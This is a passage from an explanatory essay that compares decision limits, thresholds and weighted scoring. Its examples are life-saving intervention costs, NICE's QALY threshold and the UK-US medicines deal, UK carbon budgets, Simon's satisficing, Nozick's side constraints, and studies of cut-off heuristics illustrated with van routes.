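Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, pointed out that many of the measures were never put into effect. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, was never proposed. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study, the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 into effect. Taking money from a programme that nobody runs can't save anyone. A rejected measure is also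 poor evidence of inconsistent limits, since the government refused to pay for it.

Tengs said that the follow-up study assumed no use for only 20 of its 185 measures. It must therefore have assumed partial use of at least 59 measures that the agency never put into effect. Tengs said experts had estimated how far firms adopted these measures voluntarily. Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life-year, and the study didn't list its assumptions for each measure.

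Some of the spread also comes from analysts reaching different estimates for the same measure, and a government couldn't save lives by moving money in response to those differences. The list includes two estimates for controlling arsenic from glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year, and two for banning a type of foam insulation, $11,000 and $220,000.

The figures also leave out benefits other than longer lives, such as fewer non-fatal illnesses and less damage to ecosystems. They also discount future life-years by 5 per cent a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year today. This lowers the value of preventing cancers that take decades to develop. The usual defence is that without discounting, it would always be better to invest the money and save more lives later. Heinzerling replied that nobody behaves this way, and that controlling pollution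 decades from now won't prevent the deaths that today's pollution causes.

In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), Tengs argued that moving resources to more cost-effective measures would save more lives for the same money. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Heinzerling narrowed the first objection. She accepted that a study may include measures that nobody has adopted, but said it may not count their cost as money available to spend elsewhere.

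Given these criticisms, the study is good evidence that costs per life-year varied widely, but weak evidence of how many lives a reallocation would have saved, which it put at 60,200. Toxin control, where most of the doubtful entries were, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the gain, while medicine accounted for more than half. However, imaginary savings on toxin controls may have paid for part of the gain.

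### A price in place of a budget

One way to avoid conflicting prices is to apply a single price to every decision. England's National Health Service (NHS) does something like this for new medicines. It relies on the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) to compare each medicine's cost with its benefit, and does not divide its limited budget between diseases.

The unit of benefit is the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which combines length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and so do two years at half of full quality. NICE divides a medicine's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings compared with current treatment. If a medicine costs £60,000 more and adds two QALYs, the ratio is £30,000 per QALY. NICE compares this ratio with a threshold, though its committees also consider other factors.

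For more than 20 years the standard threshold was £20,000–£30,000. In December 2025 the government agreed to raise it to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States, and NICE has used the new range since April 2026. For medicines that had failed under the old range but might pass under the new one, NICE planned to add £5,000 to the maximum its committee had accepted. NICE expects the higher range to let it recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70.

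NICE also sets some different prices deliberately. For ultra-rare diseases the threshold is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because it is hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for very small groups of patients. At £300,000 per QALY, £1 million buys about 3 QALYs, compared with 29 at £35,000. Unequal prices aren't always a mistake, but comparing them shows how many QALYs are given up by making the exception.

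The best argument for a threshold is that it allows separate decisions. A committee can assess a cancer drug without knowing about the next asthma drug, just as whoever ran the workshop's chair line could choose its hours without knowing about tables. A threshold also treats a QALY the same way in most diseases, which separate budgets would not.

The best argument for a budget is that a threshold doesn't limit total spending. If many medicines pass, spending rises, and a company that would have accepted £20,000 per QALY can ask for £35,000. England therefore also has a rebate scheme, under which companies repay part of their revenue when spending on branded medicines exceeds an agreed level. The trade deal weakened this control too, by cutting the rebate rate from 23 to 14.5 per cent.

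### What a higher threshold displaces

A threshold can replace a budget only if it matches what the NHS pays for an extra QALY elsewhere, which is the multiplier on its budget constraint. In an example from Medical Xpress (2015), a medicine costs the NHS an extra £10 million a year and adds 333 QALYs, at £30,000 each. If other NHS care produces a QALY for £13,000, the same money would have bought 769 QALYs there, so approving the medicine causes a net loss of 436 QALYs a year.

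Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that this cost of displaced care is the only valid basis for the threshold. The original range came from judgement, because no estimates existed when NICE began. Several later studies put the cost of an extra QALY at about £13,000 or less. *Beyond the Margin* (2026) instead divides total health spending by the health it may have produced, and gets an average of £30,300 to £44,150 per QALY. But an approval displaces care at the margin, not average care. The two estimates are also hard to reconcile, because the average cost would be lower than the marginal cost if the NHS funded its best-value care first, and here it is higher.

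The government uses more than one price for a QALY. *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), notes that the Treasury values a QALY at £70,000, while the health department puts the cost of producing one in the NHS at £15,000. These figures support a larger NHS budget more than a higher threshold. An extra £1 million would buy about 67 QALYs if spent on existing care, worth £4.7 million at the Treasury's value, but only about 29 if spent on new medicines at £35,000 per QALY.

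The new medicines that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 produced about 3.75 million QALYs. According to the University of York, spending the same money on existing services could have produced 5 million. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional £1 billion a year spent on new medicines would cause about 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs, which implies one QALY lost for about every £8,300 spent. At the £13,000 per QALY they quote elsewhere in the article, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs, so even estimates on the same side of the debate differ considerably.

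Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026) give the largest estimate, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*. Assuming that the NHS gets no extra money to pay for the deal, they estimate that it will cost the NHS in England an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to 229,000 excess deaths. These figures cover the whole deal, including the lower rebates and a commitment to double the share of national income spent on new medicines, not only the threshold.

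*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026), a reply, objects that the calculation gives no value to the medicines, that their prices often fall by more than 90 per cent once patents expire, and that the NHS might cut its least useful services instead of average ones. It also argues that the method is suspect because applying it to recent pay rises for resident doctors gives 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. But pay rises displace other care too, so that estimate could still be right.

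The omission of benefits is the stronger objection, because they could offset much of the loss. On a rough calculation, if all the extra money bought QALYs at £35,000 each and displaced care that produced them at £15,000 each, the medicines would make up for 43 per cent of the health lost. If they produced QALYs at £25,000 each, they would make up for 60 per cent. In either case the deal would still reduce health overall, unless later price falls or benefits outside the NHS closed the gap. The medicines would make up for much less if, as Cross and colleagues expect, most of the money went on higher prices for medicines that the NHS would have bought anyway.

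The reply also counts investment and tariff-free exports among the benefits, and says the choice involves more than health. The UK government made a related argument when it proposed that ministers should set the threshold, citing democratic accountability for decisions that affect NHS resources and wider government aims. This is a reasonable case for letting ministers decide, but a threshold that includes a payment for industrial policy no longer measures the health lost elsewhere when the NHS funds a medicine. Patients whose care is cut as a result have no way of knowing that industrial policy was part of the reason.

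In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal is good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*). In November the ABPI estimated that the higher threshold could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*), but that estimate includes only the patients who gain.

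### Carbon targets and carbon prices

The United Kingdom first sets a limit on greenhouse gas emissions, then derives a price from it. Its *carbon budgets* are legally binding five-year caps. The UK government's *Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan* explains that they cover the whole economy, so one sector can emit more if another emits less. This avoids the conflicting prices that a separate cap for each sector could create. The current budget runs from 2023 to 2027. In June 2026 the government proposed a cap of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, with emissions 87 per cent below their 1990 level, according to Argus Media's *UK government aims for GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026).

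Officials also need a price to decide whether a particular regulation is worth its cost, and they can derive one from a target. Suppose three groups of measures can each cut emissions by 10 million tonnes, at £50, £150 and £300 a tonne. A target of 25 million tonnes requires part of the third group, so the carbon value is £300 a tonne. Any new measure that costs less than that per tonne is worth adopting, because it replaces some of the most expensive cuts. With a target of 15 million tonnes, the value would be £150.

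The official carbon value for 2025 is £273 a tonne, rising to £398 by 2050, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025). Departments should also test values 50 per cent higher and lower. The government valued the carbon savings from one set of heating regulations at £153 million, but across this range they could be worth anything from £77 million to £230 million. A common value still prevents one department from rejecting a cut in emissions at £100 a tonne while another pays £400.

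The alternative is to use the *social cost of carbon*, an estimate of the damage each additional tonne causes through extreme weather, rising seas and other harm. If the damage is £200 a tonne, the first two groups of measures are worthwhile and the third isn't, so the country should cut 20 million tonnes and miss the target.

One reason to derive the value from the target is that estimates of damage are highly uncertain, which is partly why the government doesn't use them. Once the target is law, officials also need to find the cheapest way to meet it, and they can't work that out from the damage per tonne. If they used £200 in the example, they would reject measures costing £250 a tonne and later have to pay £300 a tonne for the same cuts.

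The argument for pricing the damage from emissions is that a carbon value derived from a target can't be used to judge that target. A stricter target raises the carbon value, which makes every policy that cuts emissions look better, even if the last cuts cost far more than the damage they prevent. Checking whether they do requires an estimate of the damage, even if it is rough.

A limit and a price have different effects when costs are higher than expected. If every measure in the example cost twice as much, the target of 25 million tonnes would still hold, but the last cuts would cost £600 a tonne. With a fixed price of £200, only the first group would remain worthwhile, and emissions would fall by just 10 million tonnes. A limit is safer if a small excess could cause severe damage, and a price is safer if costs could rise steeply and a few extra tonnes do little harm.

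A carbon price set by a cap falls when the cap becomes easier to meet. The price that firms pay for emissions permits is separate from the official carbon value, but it also depends on a cap. In *Traded carbon values used for modelling purposes, 2025*, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero models this price when economic growth is low and fossil fuels are expensive. Firms emit less anyway, so a lower price is enough to keep them within the cap. A price based on damage would stay about the same, and firms would make cuts beyond those the cap requires.

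## When can limits reasonably replace combining preferences?

A fleet manager who doubts that 45 kWh is the right limit could score the routes with a value function instead. The manager would then have to say how many minutes a kWh is worth, and many people can't. Herbert Simon built a theory of choice on this difficulty. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices make the calculations economists attributed to them. He thought that they often choose an option that reaches their *aspiration level* for a criterion, which is the level they regard as good enough.

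### Looking for a good enough option

Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. This cut-off treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally acceptable, although any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon argued that the seller may never have to compare the two, because offers often come one at a time and he must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that a cut-off can be a fair approximation when extra money matters less and less to the seller as the price rises.

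In an appendix, Simon worked out the best cut-off for offers that come one at a time. On any day, it equals the average price the seller can expect by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. On that day the seller accepts any offer, and the average is $16,000. On the second day he should therefore refuse $12,000 and accept $20,000. This means he can expect an average of $17,333 if he waits past the first day, so on the first day he should accept only $20,000. No other rule earns more on average, but finding this one requires knowing the probabilities. Simon expected most sellers to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

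The van driver can see all the routes at once, so the first reply doesn't apply. A driver who wanted only to arrive within 90 minutes using at most 45 kWh, and who looked at route D first, would take D, even though C is faster and uses less charge. Maximising one criterion avoids most of this loss, because the driver keeps searching after finding an acceptable route.

Simon later remarked, in a passage Quade quotes, that the choice of which constraint to call the goal is largely a matter of convenience. He says people single out one constraint because it motivates them or guides their search for options. That is a fair description of how many organisations work, but an objective affects choices differently from a minimum level, since more of it is always better.

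Aspiration levels also change. Simon suggested that they rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't, so people usually find something good enough eventually. A driver who hoped to arrive within 70 minutes can settle for 76, but the battery's capacity doesn't adjust in this way.

### Criteria with no common measure

Simon thought cut-offs were especially useful for a person whose values have no "common denominator", such as someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. The person can set a minimum for each and reject any job that falls short on one of them. *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (Augier, 2009) describes how Simon's colleagues applied similar ideas to organisations, whose goals sometimes can't be measured on a common scale either.

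Philosophers test whether two options are incomparable or equally good by slightly improving one of them. Suppose someone can't say whether a teaching job is better than a bank job. If the two were equally good, an extra £100 a year from the bank would make the bank job better. If the person still has no preference, the jobs were not equally good. No single score can represent that judgement, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

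Limits let this person rule out some jobs without setting an exchange rate between salary and prestige. The salary has to cover the rent, for example, and anyone can work out that minimum from a household budget. But limits don't make the remaining jobs comparable. Taking the one with the highest salary would rank them by salary alone, and the person never held that ranking. Someone with truly incomparable values therefore has no better reason to maximise one criterion among the remaining jobs than to use a weighted sum.

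Simon claimed only that people generally don't have a set of weights for comparing criteria, not that the criteria are incomparable. People might still be able to work out weights with time and help. If so, the argument for limits is that they save effort, and that argument is weaker when the decision is important enough to justify the work.

### One limit for each party

Simon's rule also applies to group decisions if an acceptable option must be good enough for every member. For the van, the depot could limit the charge, the customer could set the deadline and the accounts office could cap the tolls. They would not have to agree on how much a minute is worth. Quade says one way for a group to simplify its objectives is to agree on a minimum level for all but the most important one. He also mentions Kenneth Arrow's proof that, under a few reasonable assumptions, no general procedure can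 turn the members' separate rankings into a group ranking.

Limits avoid only part of that problem, because the group still has to choose the objective and the level of each limit. Under the 45 kWh limit, the customer gets route B, which is four minutes faster than C but requires the depot to supply 12 kWh more. If the group had instead minimised charge subject to an 80-minute deadline, the depot would have got C. Each party also has a reason to ask for more than it needs, since the burden falls on the others. A customer who could easily wait 80 minutes but demands 76 makes the depot supply the extra 12 kWh.

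A limit is easier to check afterwards than a weighted sum. The depot can read the battery meter and see whether the van used more than 45 kWh. To check that the driver chose the route with the best weighted sum, it would have to reconstruct every route that was open at the time. It would have to do the same to check that the driver chose the fastest route within the limit.

### Rights as limits on action

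The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a moral argument for limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished treating rights as *side constraints*, which restrict what each person may do, from aiming to minimise the total number of violations. Suppose a mob will kill five people unless the police punish someone they know to be innocent. Minimising violations favours the punishment, because one violation is fewer than five, but a side constraint forbids it because the police would commit that violation themselves.

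In the notation used earlier, g(x) counts only the violations that the agent commits by doing x, not those other people commit, and its limit is zero. Nozick justified this limit on the grounds that people are separate individuals, each with only one life. A depot can move battery charge from one van to another because the same company bears the loss and receives the gain. But when someone sacrifices one person for five others, there is no larger being that both loses and gains.

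Critics find it odd to hold that rights violations are terrible and also forbid the one act that would reduce their number. A defender can answer that a right is supposed to protect its holder from being used for other people's benefit, and that it can't do this if people may violate it whenever that would mean fewer violations overall. This is a good answer for anyone who thinks it matters who causes a harm as well as how much harm there is, but someone who cares only about the total will not accept it.

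Nozick left open whether a side constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe. If it could, the right it protects could be outweighed after all, though only by a very great harm. If an act only might violate a right, the difficulties in the example of the two skiers also arise.

### What a limit hides

Decision analysts object that anyone who sets a limit makes a trade-off without stating it. In *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) argue that a choice with several objectives is essentially about how much of one the decision maker would give up for a fixed gain in another. A limit implies extreme trade-offs. No gain on the other criteria can justify exceeding it even slightly, but any gain in the objective, however small, justifies using more of the limited resource until the limit is reached.

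Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) note in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* that studies comparing benefits with costs while keeping risk to an "acceptable level" still require difficult value judgements, because somebody has to decide what level is acceptable.

Those judgements can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Quade repeats an example from Hitch and McKean in which analysts comparing weapon systems had to keep casualties below a set level. At the margin, the solutions cost $100 million per life saved, and the same resources could have saved many more lives. The people who set the limit would probably have relaxed it if they had known this.

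Weights can hide value judgements as much as limits can. Quade also quotes the policy analyst Harry Hatry, who complained that when analysts combine everything into one measure of effectiveness, they bury judgements that decision makers seldom see or understand. With a limit, analysts can at least solve the problem again at another level to see how much of the objective they give up to meet it. The objection to limits therefore applies mainly when nobody varies them.

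### A route just over the line

Suppose a new route takes 61 minutes and uses 45.1 kWh. This exceeds the 45 kWh limit by 0.1 kWh, so the van has to take route B and arrives 15 minutes later.

If the van has only 45 kWh of charge, that is the right answer. On a 100-kilometre trip with steady consumption, it would stop about 200 metres short of the customer, and a faster journey wouldn't make up for that.

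Now suppose the battery holds 50 kWh and the company has chosen to keep 5 kWh in reserve, because the charge a route needs varies from day to day. The figures for each route are averages, and we can assume a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 kWh. The battery has a 5.1 per cent chance of running flat on the new route, compared with 0.4 per cent on B. Whether saving 15 minutes is worth the extra risk depends on how long a breakdown delays the delivery. The last two columns add the average delay to the travel time.

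| Route | Time (minutes) | Average charge (kWh) | Chance of running flat | Average time with 4-hour breakdowns | Average time with 8-hour breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New route | 61 | 45.1 | 5.1% | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| New route if it used slightly less | 61 | 45.0 | 4.8% | 72.5 | 83.9 |
| B | 76 | 42.0 | 0.4% | 76.9 | 77.8 |

The new route is better than B if a breakdown delays the van by less than about five and a quarter hours, and worse if the delay is longer. But the limit doesn't depend on the length of the delay. Because the new route uses 45.1 kWh, the limit forbids it even if a breakdown lasts only four hours. If the route used 45.0 kWh, the limit would allow it, and the van would take it even if a breakdown lasted eight hours. Yet the 0.1 kWh difference hardly affects the averages.

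The manager may still have good reasons for a firm rule. Drivers in a hurry may underestimate the risk, and if 4.9 kWh is close enough to 5, then 4.8 is close enough to 4.9, so the reserve could shrink a little at a time. A fixed figure prevents this and is easy to enforce. These reasons justify losing some minutes on the occasional route. They are poor reasons to keep the figure at 45 if the 61-minute route is available every day, because the manager could approve that route in advance, and drivers still wouldn't have to judge how much reserve is enough.

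### How people choose, and what cut-offs lose

People often screen options with cut-offs. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) starts from *elimination by aspects*, a rule that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. The decision maker discards every option below a cut-off on the most important criterion, then does the same with the next criterion until one option remains. Payne found in 1976 that people rely more on simplifying rules of this kind as the number of options grows. He and others also observed people shortening a list by elimination and then comparing the remaining options in more detail.

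To measure what such rules lose, Payne and colleagues ran simulated choices with two, five or eight options and the same range of criteria. They drew the values at random and treated the option with the highest weighted sum as the right answer. A rule's accuracy was

(score of the option it picks − score of a random pick) / (highest score − score of a random pick).

If the best option scores 700, a random pick scores 500 and the rule's choice scores 630, its accuracy is 65 per cent. Effort was measured by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values.

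With no time limit, elimination by aspects achieved about two thirds of the possible accuracy and took 85 steps on average, compared with 160 for the weighted sum. Other shortcuts did better under certain conditions. When the weights were very unequal, choosing the best option on the most important criterion was about 90 per cent accurate with about 40 per cent of the effort. When the weights were similar and the list included dominated options, adding up the criteria with equal weights was 89 per cent accurate with about half the effort.

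Of the cut-off rules, *satisficing*, which takes the first option that passes every cut-off, as in Simon's theory, had the worst results. It did reasonably well when the list could include dominated options, but very poorly when it couldn't. This makes sense because, when no option dominates another, each has some weakness to weigh against its strengths, and a list of passes and failures doesn't record the size of either.

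Time pressure changed how the rules ranked on accuracy. When a rule could use only 50 steps, the accuracy of the weighted sum fell to about 20 per cent in one type of problem, because it examined some options thoroughly and ran out of steps before reaching the others. The accuracy of elimination by aspects fell only from 69 to 56 per cent on average, and it was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem. Eliminating all but three options and then applying a weighted sum did well in every type of problem when there was time to finish.

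In two experiments, Payne and colleagues found that people changed their methods largely as the simulation recommended. Pachur (2022) describes a similar pattern in later research: when people are short of time, they rely more on rules that don't let one criterion make up for another, and these rules work best when one criterion matters much more than the others.

These simulations measure how closely a cut-off imitates a weighted sum, so they can't show that the weighted sum was right. If the van has only 45 kWh and the weights favour route A, a rule that picks A is scored as correct even though the van would run out of charge on the way. The simulated decision makers also knew their weights exactly, which real people may not.

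### Are stated weights more reliable?

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, identifies 12 common mistakes in judging how much of one objective would make up for a loss on another. Weights are easy to misjudge because "time is twice as important as charge" has no definite meaning until someone says how much of each. According to *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting*, a weight reflects what people would trade only if it is proportional to the value of a one-unit change, and analysts too often neglect this.

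Suppose the driver does say that time is twice as important, and an analyst scores each criterion from 0 for the worst route on the list to 100 for the best. Among A, B and C, times span 20 minutes and charges span 20 kWh, so a kWh is worth half a minute and A wins. Now suppose the list also includes a route that takes 120 minutes and uses 30 kWh. Nobody would choose it, because C dominates it, but it widens the span of times to 60 minutes. Each minute then counts a third as much, so a kWh is worth 1.5 minutes and C wins. With a limit of 45 kWh, B wins whether or not the extra route is on the list.

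Weighted scoring can also count the same concern twice when criteria overlap. In *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, a guide to the psychology of multi-criteria decision analysis, Morton and Fasolo warn that adding up weighted scores requires independent criteria. If an analyst gives separate weights to population density and to the number of people living within five miles, the total weight on population can be far higher than anyone intended. Two overlapping limits do less harm, because an option that meets the stricter one will usually meet the other.

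Hobbs and Rowe (1981), in *A Comparison of Regional Screening Methods*, compared the limits and weights that experts gave in imaginary searches for nuclear power station sites. The criteria included population, land use and access to water.

The first search covered western Maryland, divided into about 18,500 cells of 91 acres each, and used 17 criteria. One official supplied both the cut-offs and the weights. About 9 per cent of the land passed all the cut-offs, but only a third of those cells were also in the top 9 per cent by the weights. Two unrelated selections of that size would share about 9 per cent of their cells, so the methods agreed much more than chance would produce, though they still disagreed about most of the land that either one selected.

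In a second search of the same region with fewer criteria, 14 experts gave both cut-offs and weights, and the two methods picked the same areas for only two of them. When Hobbs and Rowe used the group's median cut-offs and mean weights, the areas overlapped by less than half on average. In a third search, covering the western United States, the two methods disagreed more than they agreed for three of the six people compared.

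Hobbs and Rowe concluded that the cut-offs forced trade-offs the experts would not have accepted directly, but their evidence was the experts' weights, which were also unstable. In the first search, five people gave weights both by rating each criterion's importance and by saying how much of one criterion they would trade for another. The areas selected by one person's two sets of weights overlapped by 52 per cent on average, compared with 62 per cent for two different people who both used ratings. Changing the method therefore altered the selection about as much as changing the person did.

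Weighting methods agreed better in the second and third searches, but the experts had used three similar methods on the same day and may have tried to be consistent. The cut-offs had one advantage in the second search, where Hobbs and Rowe found that differences between people had little effect on the areas selected. That helps a group that has to agree, though it doesn't show that the cut-offs were right. Hobbs and Rowe didn't test which areas contained better sites, so their results show that the choice between limits and weights matters, but not which gives better decisions.

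### Tests for choosing a method

Hobbs and Rowe recommend cut-offs for mandatory legal and engineering requirements, and weights for discretionary criteria. *Multiobjective Power Plant Siting Methods* (1980) notes that screening by exclusion assumes that nobody may violate the criteria. It may not be obvious which criteria are mandatory, because people sometimes describe a preference as a requirement.

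One way to test whether a criterion belongs among the limits is to offer the decision maker an option slightly over the limit and keep improving it on the other criteria. A driver whose battery holds 45 kWh will refuse a route that needs 45.1, whether it takes 61 minutes or 10. A manager who wants to keep some charge in reserve might refuse such a route at 75 minutes but accept it at 61. If no improvement changes the decision maker's answer, the criterion belongs among the limits. Otherwise, they are willing to trade, and the point at which they accept gives a first estimate of the trade-off rate.

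Another test is whether unused allowance has any value. Routes B and C are both within the limit, so a limit on charge is not enough for a driver who would rather save 12 kWh than four minutes. If the driver always takes the faster route, however much charge the other would save, maximising speed within the limit ranks the two correctly.

Before relying on a value function, an analyst can ask for the weights twice, using different methods and preferably some weeks apart. If both sets of weights rank the same option first, their differences don't matter. If the top option keeps changing, the weights are too uncertain to settle the choice. The analyst should test the limits in the same way, because a stated reserve of 5 kWh that becomes 3 kWh a month later is no more reliable than an unstable weight. When several parties are involved, the analyst should ask each for its limit before and after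 showing it the options, to find out whether the figure depends on which option the party wants.

Often only some criteria are true limits. It is then sensible to apply those limits first and use a value function to choose among the remaining options. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey of methods for the RAND Corporation, similarly found that a combination of methods is often more feasible than any single one.

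The van's battery rules out A, and a weighted sum can then select either B or C. The driver only has to decide whether 12 kWh is worth more than four minutes, which doesn't require a complete value function.

This procedure can fail if chosen cut-offs are treated as true limits, because the value function is never applied to the options they remove. Bell and colleagues describe a safer use of constraints: eliminating only options that people already know are not the best. With a 50 kWh battery, a required reserve of 5 kWh would remove the 61-minute route before anyone had considered how bad a breakdown would be, while a reserve of 4 kWh would keep it. The analyst can loosen each chosen cut-off in this way and see whether the winner changes. If it does, the cut-off is determining the result, and whoever set it should be able to say why the new winner is unacceptable.
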